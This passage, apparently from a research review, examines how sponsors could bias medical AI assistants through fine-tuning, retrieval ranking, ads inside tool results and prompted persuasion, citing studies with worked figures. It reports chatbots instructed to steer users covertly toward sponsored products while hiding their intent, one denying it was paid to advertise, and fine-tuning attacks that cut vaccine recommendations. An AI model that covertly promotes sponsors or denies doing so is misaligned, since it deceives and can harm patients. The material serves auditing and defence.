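*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* compares two common techniques, and a developer could use either to add a brand preference deliberately. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with approved answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In direct preference optimisation, the developer uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one marked, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other.

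A model trained on example answers learns a brand preference from how often those answers recommend each brand. Suppose medicines A, B, C and D would all suit the patients in a set of examples, and 60% of the approved answers recommend A. A doctor who checked the examples one by one would find no mistake, because every recommended medicine is suitable. But training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the approved answer. If nothing in the questions predicts which medicine the answer will name, the average penalty is lowest when the model recommends A 60% of the time.

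Ratings can have a similar effect even if the raters lean only slightly towards A. Suppose they compare pairs of equally good answers, one recommending A and the other recommending B, C or D. Without a bias, they would choose A's answer half the time, but they choose it 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, converts this into a difference in score of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Training then favours answers with higher scores, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, the result is:

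*new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + score difference / β*

β is the strength of the penalty. If the model recommended A in 35% of its answers before training, a β of 1 raises the share to about 40%, and a β of 0.5 raises it to about 45%. A β of 0.1 lets the model move much further from its earlier behaviour and raises the share to 80%, a 45-point increase, even though the raters were only five points away from an even split. Real training rarely reaches the theoretical result, and real answers differ in many other ways, so the effect could be much smaller.

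Raters may lean towards A just because they have heard of it. Honest ratings could thus strengthen a brand preference the model had already learned from its training text. A company could also create the lean deliberately, since it chooses the raters and tells them what to reward. Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, warn that a biased choice of raters, or biased instructions to them, could shape a model this way.

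### Training models to advertise

Researchers already train models to put advertisements into answers, though not to favour one company's medicine. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) assembled 58,999 answers containing advertisements. Language models wrote nearly all of them, and 623 came from sponsored passages in YouTube videos. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 10,014 of the better answers and tested it on 100 new cases.

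Fine-tuning improved the model's scores on measures that matter to users and to advertisers. As a share of the maximum, relevance to the question rose from 59% to 85% and coherence from 63% to 78%. The score for presenting the advertisement effectively rose from 67% to 81%, and the score for how likely a reader would be to click from 54% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer can serve users and advertisers at once.

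That conclusion depends on a narrow idea of what serves the user, because none of the four scores measures whether the advertised product is a good choice for the person asking. A fluent, relevant answer that led a patient to a needlessly expensive drug could score well on all of them. The scores are also based on judging the text, not on tracking what people clicked or bought.

Zhang and colleagues identify four ways to connect a question to a product, one of which is to find the emotion behind the question and present the product as relief. This may be harmless in an answer about headphones, but many people who ask about insomnia or a frightening diagnosis are distressed. They also suggest adjusting the strength of the advertising to the user, with "seamlessly integrated, low-intensity brand mentions" for people wary of risk. They argue that the same control could keep commercial influence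 below a fixed limit, which an auditor might find useful.

This training teaches a general skill, because the model receives the advertisement along with the question. A deployer could use the same fine-tuned model for a different advertiser in every conversation. The sponsor's name would be in the context, not the weights, so someone with access to the context could find it.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, trained a model to judge where an advertisement should go. For each of 258 conversations, they kept the answer and the advertisement fixed and asked people to compare four positions for the advertisement. This produced 18,576 human judgements, half with the advertisement labelled and half without. They used some of these to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by direct preference optimisation.

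Before training, the small model correctly predicted people's choices in 40% of the labelled comparisons and 37% of the unlabelled ones. Random guessing among the three possible answers would get 33%. After training on fewer than 19,000 judgements, the model reached 51% and 56%, better than all eight large models in the test. A company could use such a model to make advertisements less annoying. It could also use the model's scores to train another model to write advertisements, including unlabelled ones, that people mind less.

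A deployer may not need to fine-tune its main model. Ai and colleagues describe PILA, a separate program that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content. An auditor who examined only the main model would find nothing wrong with it.

*NaiAD* and *LLMAdBench* show that the techniques exist and work to some degree. Neither tested a health assistant in use, and neither reports that a company paid to have its product favoured.

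### What altered training data does to medical answers

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's models on examples containing bad medical advice, then tested them on hospital patients' notes. Fine-tuning reduced the share of cases in which GPT-4o recommended vaccination from 88% to 20%. A malicious prompt had a larger effect, reducing it to 6%.

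The experiment also included a model fine-tuned on unaltered examples, which recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases. This is the better baseline because it separates the effect of the bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Against this baseline, the altered examples lowered the recommendation rate by 79 percentage points rather than 68.

These changes are much larger than a sponsor would want, since an assistant that stopped recommending vaccines would soon attract attention. A small shift among acceptable medicines might take less training because it would not have to overcome the model's medical knowledge, but this is an untested guess.

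In *When helpfulness backfires*, medical researchers fine-tuned two models on only 300 example answers about brand-name drugs and their generics, hoping to make the models handle misleading requests better. A sponsor could use a similarly small set, although nobody has established how many examples it would take to shift a choice between acceptable drugs by ten points.

The nearest known case of an outside interest trained into a widely used model involves the Chinese government. Anibal and colleagues asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whether China's strict COVID-19 policy had violated civil liberties. The model defended the policy and praised the Communist Party's leadership. When asked the equivalent question about the United States, it set out arguments on both sides. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered that China's policy had seriously infringed civil liberties.

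Anibal and colleagues attribute the slant to fine-tuning, which is plausible but unproven, because the training text could also have contributed. They used few questions, so the comparison shows that the slant exists but not how common it is. No sponsor was involved and no product gained, but the case shows that a company can release a popular model whose answers on a health topic consistently favour one party.

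### Fine-tuning compared with a system prompt

Fine-tuning costs much more than adding a line to a system prompt, because it requires examples or ratings, computing time and tests to check that the model still works. But a small team can do it. *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning three small open-weight models on the records of thousands of patients to suggest diabetes treatment. The method saved computing time by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. A deployer that rents a closed model can fine-tune it only if the developer allows it.

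A preference added by fine-tuning is also harder to remove than a line in a prompt. To undo it, a company must return to an earlier version of the model or train again. If the developer added the preference, every deployer of the model gets it, including those that have never heard of the sponsor. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 10 million times from one website. The search company Perplexity had to reduce the pro-government slant in its version itself.

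When a deployer switches to a newer model, however, it can keep the same prompt, including the sponsor's line. A preference in the old model's weights is lost unless the developer trains the new model on the same examples or ratings. Because new models arrive every few months, a sponsor that paid for fine-tuning might have to pay for it repeatedly.

Users may also find it harder to counteract a trained preference. In the flight experiments, asking for a neutral comparison almost cancelled the effect of the sponsor's instruction, but that instruction was the only source of bias. If training has made a model more likely to mention a brand and describe it favourably, the comparison itself could be biased. In the *Nature Health* study, models responded only weakly to requests for cheaper drugs, which also suggests that such preferences are hard to counteract, although nobody had deliberately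 trained those models to favour a brand.

Fine-tuning is also less precise, because the same weights produce every answer. A model trained to recommend medicine A to patients who could take any of four medicines might also recommend it to patients who should not take it. Even harmless training can change a model's advice. In the vaccine experiment, GPT-4o recommended an MRI scan in 30% of cases before fine-tuning and in 46% after training on unaltered examples. The researchers regarded the model's overall performance as similar, but the increase would favor a maker of MRI scanners. An investigator who compared only the original and fine-tuned models could mistake such a change for a sponsor's influence.

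Side effects of the training could expose a sponsor, but the weights themselves reveal little about how a model was trained. DeepSeek published its weights, but its technical report did not describe the training that Anibal and colleagues suspect. Researchers with access to a model can search it for trained-in objectives, though this is much harder than reading a prompt.

The evidence outside the model is better. One employee can write a prompt, but fine-tuning usually leaves behind training examples, rater instructions, training records and computing bills. More people see these materials and might object, as some employees at Practice Fusion did. The examples alone may not prove intent, since a set in which 60% of answers recommend A could reflect what doctors prescribe. An email requesting that percentage would be much stronger evidence.

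Keeping the older version of a model also helps, because an investigator can ask both versions the same questions and count the recommendations. Outsiders can't do this once a developer withdraws the older version. Flathers and colleagues plan to publish all 35,055 of their answers partly so that later researchers will at least have a record of what the withdrawn models recommended.

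## Control over which sources the model retrieves

A deployer can favour medicine A without changing the model or its instructions by choosing which sources the model retrieves. Every article the answer draws on can be real and correctly linked, but the selection may still serve the sponsor's interests.

### From the collection to the citation

Retrieval starts with a collection of documents, which may be the open web or a library the deployer has assembled from journals, guidelines and drug labels. A trial missing from the collection can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training. A deployer could leave out a journal because it published an unfavourable trial of A, but it might also do so because the licence was too expensive.

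Software then splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and stores them in an index. Many systems store each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. A trial report may describe benefits in one passage and side effects in another, so a search may return only the benefits. A deployer could index the full reports of B's trials, including side effects, but only the abstracts of A's. It could also index A's new trials on the day they are published and B's three months after publication.

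Many assistants turn the patient's question into one or more searches. "What should I take for my blood pressure?" might become "first-line treatment hypertension". If the deployer's software quietly added A's name to the search, more of the results would be about A.

The search system gives each passage a relevance score, for example by comparing its embedding with that of the question. It may then adjust the scores, because a recent guideline should usually rank above an old case report. Only the highest-scoring passages go to the model, which writes the answer and marks which passage supports which sentence.

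A hidden bonus for the sponsor, like the bids that Qiu and Mei describe, would fit easily among these adjustments. Suppose a patient asks whether A or B works better, and the index holds one good trial that slightly favoured B and another that slightly favoured A. B's trial scores 0.82 for relevance and A's scores 0.80. The deployer adds 0.05 to anything that supports the sponsor's product:

*A's trial: 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85, against 0.82 for B's trial*

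If the model receives only the top-ranked trial, it never receives the evidence for B. It recommends A and cites a real trial that favoured A.

The bonus changes the order only when the scores are close. If B's trial had scored 0.90, it would still have come first. If B's trial leads by anything from 0 to 0.20, with every gap equally likely, the bonus puts A's trial first for a quarter of the questions. The two trials are almost equally relevant to those questions, so an expert who checked the ranking would see nothing absurd.

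Sending more passages to the model weakens the effect of the bonus, because both trials may then reach it. Their order could still matter, since *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which an item's position in a list changed what an AI agent chose. And if the model reads ten passages, the bonus can still push a document from tenth place to eleventh, where it goes unread.

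### How much a citation reveals

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They compared Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of the results page, with the first five ordinary results. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and those with citations cited 8.5 sources on average. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the ordinary top five. They relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on universities, hospitals and governments, than the ordinary results did.

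The pages behind the overviews also did worse on four of six credibility measures, including disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest. The differences were small, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone paid for them. But the results show that a company can replace most of the evidence behind its health answers by changing how it picks sources, and few users would know.

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. They found that AI Overviews linked to commercial sources less often than featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page at the top of the results.

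Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the statements attached to them. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements, give or take about 12 percentage points. By criteria that doctors had written, well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. Overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest.

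Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The model may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. In either case, a sponsor that paid for a higher place in the search results might get its link listed under the answer without changing the recommendation. An investigator who relied on the citations to work out what influenced the answer could also blame a source that had no effect on it.

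A search company may have its own reasons to prefer some sources. For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) collected 1,920 responses that Google and its Chinese rival Baidu gave to health queries. In the United States, Google's overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, including the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Google's parent company owns YouTube and can earn advertising revenue when people visit it. Several of the sites Baidu cited most were its own, although the most cited was Bohe, an independent medical site.

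Zha and Chang see this as companies sending users to their own platforms. The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. YouTube hosts thousands of separate publishers, so counting them as one source makes it look larger than any single hospital's website. The channels that Google cited most belonged to hospital groups such as Mass General Brigham. A fair test would check which the overview cites when a YouTube video and a page elsewhere are equally relevant.

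### Deals with publishers

Many medical journals charge for access, so the sources a clinical assistant can retrieve depend partly on contracts. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, lists the partners of OpenEvidence, an advertising-funded assistant for doctors. These partners include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the publisher Wiley, the Cochrane reviews and the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network.

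These are respected sources, and a clinic's marketing department should find it much harder to get its material into a tool restricted to them than into one that searches the open web. But a deal gives some trials an advantage unrelated to their quality. The assistant may have the full text of a trial in a partner's journal, but only the public abstract of an equally good trial published elsewhere. Nobes and colleagues ask how anyone can be confident that the summaries represent all the evidence when the tool lacks access to some journals.

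They also ask whether a system that puts guidelines, systematic reviews and large trials first will undervalue studies of how drugs perform in everyday practice. They write for Open Pharma, a group that promotes open communication of drug companies' research, so they have some interest in how such studies rank. Putting large trials first is normal medical practice, but it has commercial consequences because a company with a patent has more reason to pay for a large new trial than the maker of a cheap generic.

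This arrangement doesn't make a publisher a sponsor, but a sponsor could use it by paying the licence fee for a journal that had published its trials. A sponsor could also place an article in a company-funded supplement like Wyeth's. If the deal covered supplements, the article would enter the library under the journal's name. Neither is known to have happened.

### Clinics among the sources

The clearest evidence that sellers' web pages get into health answers comes from stem cell treatments, which some clinics sell for conditions the treatments have not been shown to help. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots by Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and his colleagues. They asked common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as "Are stem cells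 good for autism?" They made 540 queries, using London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto as locations, and sorted the 5,025 links in the answers by type of organisation behind them.

For-profit businesses that sell treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, or nearly 1,200. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and governments and other public institutions for 3.7%. The chatbots linked to sellers about six times as often as to public institutions.

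The share varied enormously between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six companies faced marketing from the same clinics, so marketing alone can't explain a range from 0.8% to 53%. Most of the gap probably comes from how each company searches for, ranks and cites sources. If so, a deployer can keep most sellers out of its sources, and one that lets them in bears some of the responsibility, even if no clinic has paid it.

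Of the for-profit links, 17.3%, or about 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. A clinic might also write such a page to warn parents about stem cells, but the page would still attract the same visitors.

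The study counted links rather than recommendations. A chatbot might cite a clinic for a definition, or even while advising against the treatment. Snyder worries that the answer presents the information as settled fact, with a small link to a source that looks reputable. Parents of a child with autism may then follow the link to a company that makes claims no trial supports.

Stem cells are also a hard case. HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good, study warns* describes a separate test in which chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer but struggled with stem cells. There is a lot of marketing and little good evidence about stem cells for these three conditions, so there is less independent material for a search to return. The share of links to sellers would probably be much lower than 23.4% for high blood pressure.

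### Companies that sell visibility to drug makers

Drug makers can already buy help with generative engine optimisation. In *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug* (Miller, Gregory and Vaudrey, 2026), the consultancy Precision AQ warns them that a doctor using OpenEvidence may see a competitor's three-year-old study instead of their own new trial. It recommends choosing journals, abstracts, keywords and metadata (the descriptive data attached to an article) with such tools in mind. In November, PharmaForceIQ (2026) launched Share of Answer, which audits how visible a drug maker's brands are in AI answers and suggests what to do about it. In the trade article *The invisible influencer*, Everson (2026) likewise asks how visible and useful "our evidence" is when AI tools answer scientific questions. China has a market for this help too. In *2026医药行业GEO优化白皮书*, a white paper from a Beijing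 marketing company, 刘 (2026) tells drug makers that AI answers usually recommend only two or three brands or institutions.

These pages are advertisements, so they prove that such services are on sale, but not that the services work or that many drug makers buy them.

Miller and colleagues insist that they are not proposing manipulation, and much of their advice is harmless, since doctors benefit when a good new trial is easy to find. But they also advise companies to compare what doctors see with "what your medical strategy says they should see". A company's strategy is a poor standard for judging a summary of the evidence, because a company will rarely want to draw more attention to a rival's better trial. Makers of patented drugs also gain the most from visibility, as they do from advertising, so the sources could favour expensive drugs even if every page were accurate.

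Some evidence suggests that famous companies do well in AI answers, but it doesn't establish why. EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition* describes an analysis in which the firm 5W ran more than 60 questions five times each on five AI services. 5W concluded that prominence, advertising exposure and consumer adoption drive citations. AbbVie, for example, spends heavily on television advertising and ranked well for immunology drugs. But as with the famous brands that models favour because of their training, these figures can't separate the effect of advertising from that of wide use. Questions such as "best company for diabetes drugs" also lead the model towards famous firms.

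Controlled experiments are more convincing evidence that sellers' content can influence AI search engines. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made these engines promote the writer's products. The experiments did not measure how well the drug makers' consultants do this.

### Old industry influence in new answers

A drug company may not need new content to influence a model's answers, because a search can bring up its old ghostwritten reviews. A ranking system that favors respected journals and highly cited papers will tend to place these reviews high in the results.

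Even an unbiased search can pass on a company's slant. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and Kouzy (2025) gave 22 models abstracts of cancer research and found all of them more susceptible than human experts to spin, which is wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. The models also carried spin over into plain-language summaries. But they could generally recognise spin when asked, and suitable prompts reduced its effect. A deployer could easily add such a prompt.

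A model can give one trial too much weight if it counts several articles about that trial as separate evidence. Companies often publish several articles from the same trial, and a publication plan may schedule them years ahead. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. In one case, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to assess whether erenumab, a migraine drug, reduces the number of attacks. The model already had the main report of a trial called STRIVE, and the researchers added a later analysis of the same trial. In all five runs, GPT-5.5 counted the later analysis as independent support.

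The model made this mistake even though it correctly identified which of two articles came from a different trial all ten times the researchers asked it directly. The same contrast appeared for an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs. In two further cases, telling the model to group the articles by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none.

Krishna and colleagues did not study sponsors, and they tested this on only a handful of medical topics, with mixed results for four smaller models. Still, if three of the five passages that reach the model come from one sponsor's trial, the model's answer may include the claim that several studies agree.

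A reader can guard against some of this by asking who paid for a trial. MM+M, a trade publication, describes an experiment in which doctors judged trials with different funding statements. When a trial disclosed drug company funding, the doctors were less likely to consider it rigorous and less willing to prescribe the drug, regardless of how well the trial was designed.

No equivalent test with language models has turned up. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* reports the nearest result, which is that models change their rating of a text when told who supposedly wrote it. This shows that a label can affect a model's judgement, but the study did not vary who had paid for the work.

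A model also can't discount a study because of its funding if the retrieved text doesn't mention the funding. Journals usually print the funding statement near the end of an article, so a passage about the results may reach the model without it. Deployers could attach funding information to every passage. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes software that finds funders in articles on benzene, cobalt and aspartame. When it reported that a company had funded a study, it was right at least 98% of the time. But it depends on what the articles disclose, and a ghostwritten article leaves out the sponsor's role in writing it.

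A model should judge each trial by its design rather than mark down every one that a company paid for. Drug makers fund much of the research on new medicines, and some of it is excellent. The model should mention the funding when independent studies disagree with a company-funded trial.

### Advertisements inside tool results

Some assistants also work as agents, calling outside programs to look things up or carry out tasks. A health assistant might call one tool to compare pharmacy prices and another to find a clinic. The results enter the model's context much as a retrieved article does. The company that runs the tool can therefore include an advertisement in the results, even if the deployer has no agreement with the advertiser.

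In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues looked for advertising on public servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Of the 101,363 servers that responded openly, 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements to the researchers' test queries. The study covered servers on every subject and gives no separate figure for health.

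The practice is therefore rare, at least among public tools. The researchers could not examine nearly 160,000 servers that required a login, and they did not weight the others by number of users, although one busy pharmacy tool could matter more than hundreds of unused servers.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% contained none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the advertisement. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Many of the advertisements were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission when somebody buys something.

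Operators have a reason to omit the label, because earlier experiments found that an agent is less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". This effect weakens when the system prompt says that the agent works for a booking platform. A query's topic and whether it expressed an intention to buy often changed which advertisements came back, but not how each tool labelled them. Asking where to buy a medicine, rather than how it works, could therefore bring a patient different paid links but no better disclosure.

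The researchers listed 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chatbots, including the medical advertising network Doceree. Its product places advertisements on the chat screen, not in tool results. Networks appeared to supply few of the advertisements in tool results. The tools' own operators had inserted them on about half of the 226 servers, and the researchers could not tell who had inserted them on most of the rest.

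A rule for advertising networks would therefore miss many of these advertisements. Pouryousef and colleagues propose changing the protocol so that each paid item carries a label, the advertiser's name, the reason it was selected and the destination of its link. The assistant's software could show users these details regardless of what the model wrote. Operators would still have to declare their advertisements honestly, but the software could check some declarations by looking for affiliate codes in the links.

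## Whether people notice steering and whether labels protect them

A label on a paid item protects only patients who notice it and take it into account. The best test of whether people do either comes from online shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often a chatbot persuaded people to choose a sponsored book and how often they noticed.

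### Choosing an e-book with a biased assistant

In two experiments in January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had registered their predictions beforehand. When a participant asked the chatbot for something to read, software found the five closest matches and randomly chose one of them to be the sponsored book. The sponsored books were thus no better or more famous on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

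Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the system prompt told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these chatbots persuaded strongly and never mentioned the sponsorship. Another also persuaded strongly, but participants first saw a warning that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. The last was instructed to be subtle enough to avoid suspicion.

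| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1, before and after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
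| Persuasion that hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not differ significantly between them. In the two secretive versions, the prompt also included a statement that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made the model more likely to hide the sponsorship. Participants in the experiment had consented, but a dishonest deployer could include the same statement when it was false.

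These percentages measure what people chose. The chatbot listed all five books every time, so the sponsor's advantage came from how it described them. An auditor who recorded only which products appeared would have found nothing wrong.

Under open persuasion, the models described sponsored books in 67 more words on average than rival books. They also added caveats about the rival books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. The researchers did not vary the tactics, so some of that association may reflect the kind of conversation in which a model used them. The models rarely made outright false claims. An assistant steering patients towards medicine A would hardly need to, because it could dwell on the real side effects of B, C and D.

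After choosing, participants answered a question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books they thought the assistant had favoured. The detection score is the share of marked books that really had a sponsor, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Under persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored:

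*0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%*

More than three-quarters of people suspected nothing. Those who suspected something usually identified the right book, but on the search page, the 11.7% who reported bias identified the sponsored books little better than chance.

Hiding the intent reduced the sponsor's gain, but the rate was still 40.7%, which is 13.8 points above the neutral chatbot's. Reports of bias were not significantly more common than with the neutral chatbot. A sponsor can therefore avoid almost all detection by giving up some sales.

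Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. They expected to receive the book if they kept it, though the researchers ended up paying them its price. After learning which books had been sponsored, they decided again. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced choices that people largely stood by. That is true of those in the persuasion group who had first kept the book, since about five in six of them kept it again. But most participants were not very attached to what they had picked. More than 60% of the persuasion group had already preferred a dollar to a book, although the catalogue's average price was $7.40.

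The others may have kept their books out of real conviction, or because all five books matched the request and the sponsored one was good enough. If an assistant steers patients toward one of several acceptable medicines, they may also be content because the medicine is good enough, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence that nobody had influenced the advice.

### Labels people see and labels that change their minds

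With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference of 5.7 points. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, and the two groups were recruited weeks apart, so the labels may have done nothing or helped moderately. Even with a 15.2-point reduction, 46% of people would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% with the neutral chatbot.

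The detection score of 35.1% in this group comes from a question about bias. Someone could read the word "Sponsored" and still think the recommendation was fair, so more than a third of the group may have seen the labels.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested an advertising label in *GenAI Advertising*, later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*. They had 179 people use a chatbot for half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. The chatbot worked advertisements into its answers for some participants, and for about a third of all participants it also showed a small "Sponsored" link underneath. About half of those shown the link did not notice it, and at most four people clicked it.

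Most participants who received advertisements noticed the brand names but did not always recognise them as advertising. One assumed that the chatbot had named the education companies Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. That was a reasonable guess, since models do favour famous brands without payment, but the same assumption can keep people from suspecting sponsorship. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. With GPT-4o, the larger of the two models, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements.

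About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising, far more than clicked the link. Asking was not a reliable way to find out about it, though. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. The study is better evidence of whether people notice advertising than of whether it influences them, because each group had only about 30 people and Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases.

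A larger experiment suggests that the wording of a disclosure matters a great deal. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, which set out the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

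Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw the AI notice. The notice made no meaningful difference, and nearly everyone in the group without a label already knew they were talking to a machine. Among people who could see the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. The chatbot was the same in all three groups and had no information about what people had read, so the disclosure halved the effect. The design cannot show which of the disclosed facts mattered most.

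The labels in the bookshop did not work as well. Persuasion added 34.4 points, and halving that would have required a drop of about 17 points, slightly more than the margin of error allows. People may find it easier to resist a political argument than a tempting description of a novel. Readers of the policy card also learned what the chatbot would argue and how, whereas the shoppers learned only that it would promote certain products.

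In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot to discuss a real quarrel. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. A banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" slightly reduced participants' trust in it, but left them about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

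That banner used the word "may" to describe a general tendency, whereas the policy card quoted the instructions for that particular conversation. This could explain why only the card had much effect, although flattery may simply be harder to resist than argument. Vague warnings have had limited effect in health too. *But it sounded confident* (2026) found that disclaimers on a chatbot's medical advice only modestly affected people's willingness to seek a second opinion, and that the effect depended heavily on the scenario.

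### From e-books to medicines

The bookshop results probably apply best to health products that people buy for themselves, such as supplements, home tests and cosmetic treatments. A patient can order a supplement as easily as a book, without a doctor's agreement. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the people who planned to act on the chatbot's suggestions had mostly discussed diet, exercise and health.

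Patients might be more careful with health advice because the stakes are higher. Someone who gives little thought to choosing a novel may spend an evening reading about a heart medicine. But the extra effort helps only if patients can judge the AI's answer, and few can tell whether a warning about a drug is fair or a sales tactic. Illness may also make people more inclined to trust whoever offers help.

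Even if a chatbot recommends a prescription drug, a doctor still has to prescribe it. The best evidence on whether a chatbot can influence care despite this check comes from an experiment at a large public hospital in China, which involved no sponsor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 10,000 visits and randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability.

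The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice. The share of visits ending with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share including a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those users, their prescription rate fell by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17). The changes were mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and hardly occurred among those who emphasised their own authority.

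The comparison group had no chatbot, rather than a neutral one, so part of the change may come from patients being better informed. The advice also concerned whether to take medicine at all, not which brand to take. Doctors may be more or less likely to resist a request for fewer drugs than a request for a different brand. Still, the experiment shows that advice given before an appointment can change what a doctor does, even when the doctor never sees the chatbot.

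Drug advertising has long relied on patients asking their doctors for drugs. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *Those breezy TV drug ads?* (2023) that patients who ask for a particular drug are more likely to get it, though he did not say how much more likely. His team found that only about 20% of the most heavily advertised drugs had high added benefit over other treatments, and that about $16 billion of the $22 billion spent on advertising went to the rest. His explanation is that doctors readily adopt drugs with large benefits, while drugs with small benefits need more promotion. The sponsors most willing to pay for an assistant's recommendation may therefore be those whose drugs offer the least added benefit.

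According to Kesselheim, drug companies spend far more on promotion to doctors, including office visits, consultancies and support for medical education, than on promotion to patients. An AI assistant for doctors would give companies another way to reach prescribers, and one for patients would lead patients to ask their doctors for drugs. Those requests may be more common where consultations take place online. Willis, Tham and colleagues surveyed 98 people for *Medical Students and Clinicians' Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* (2026) and found that those who also worked in virtual care reported more requests for drugs seen on social media, especially weight-loss drugs. But 85 of the 98 were medical students, so the survey provides little evidence about prescribing.

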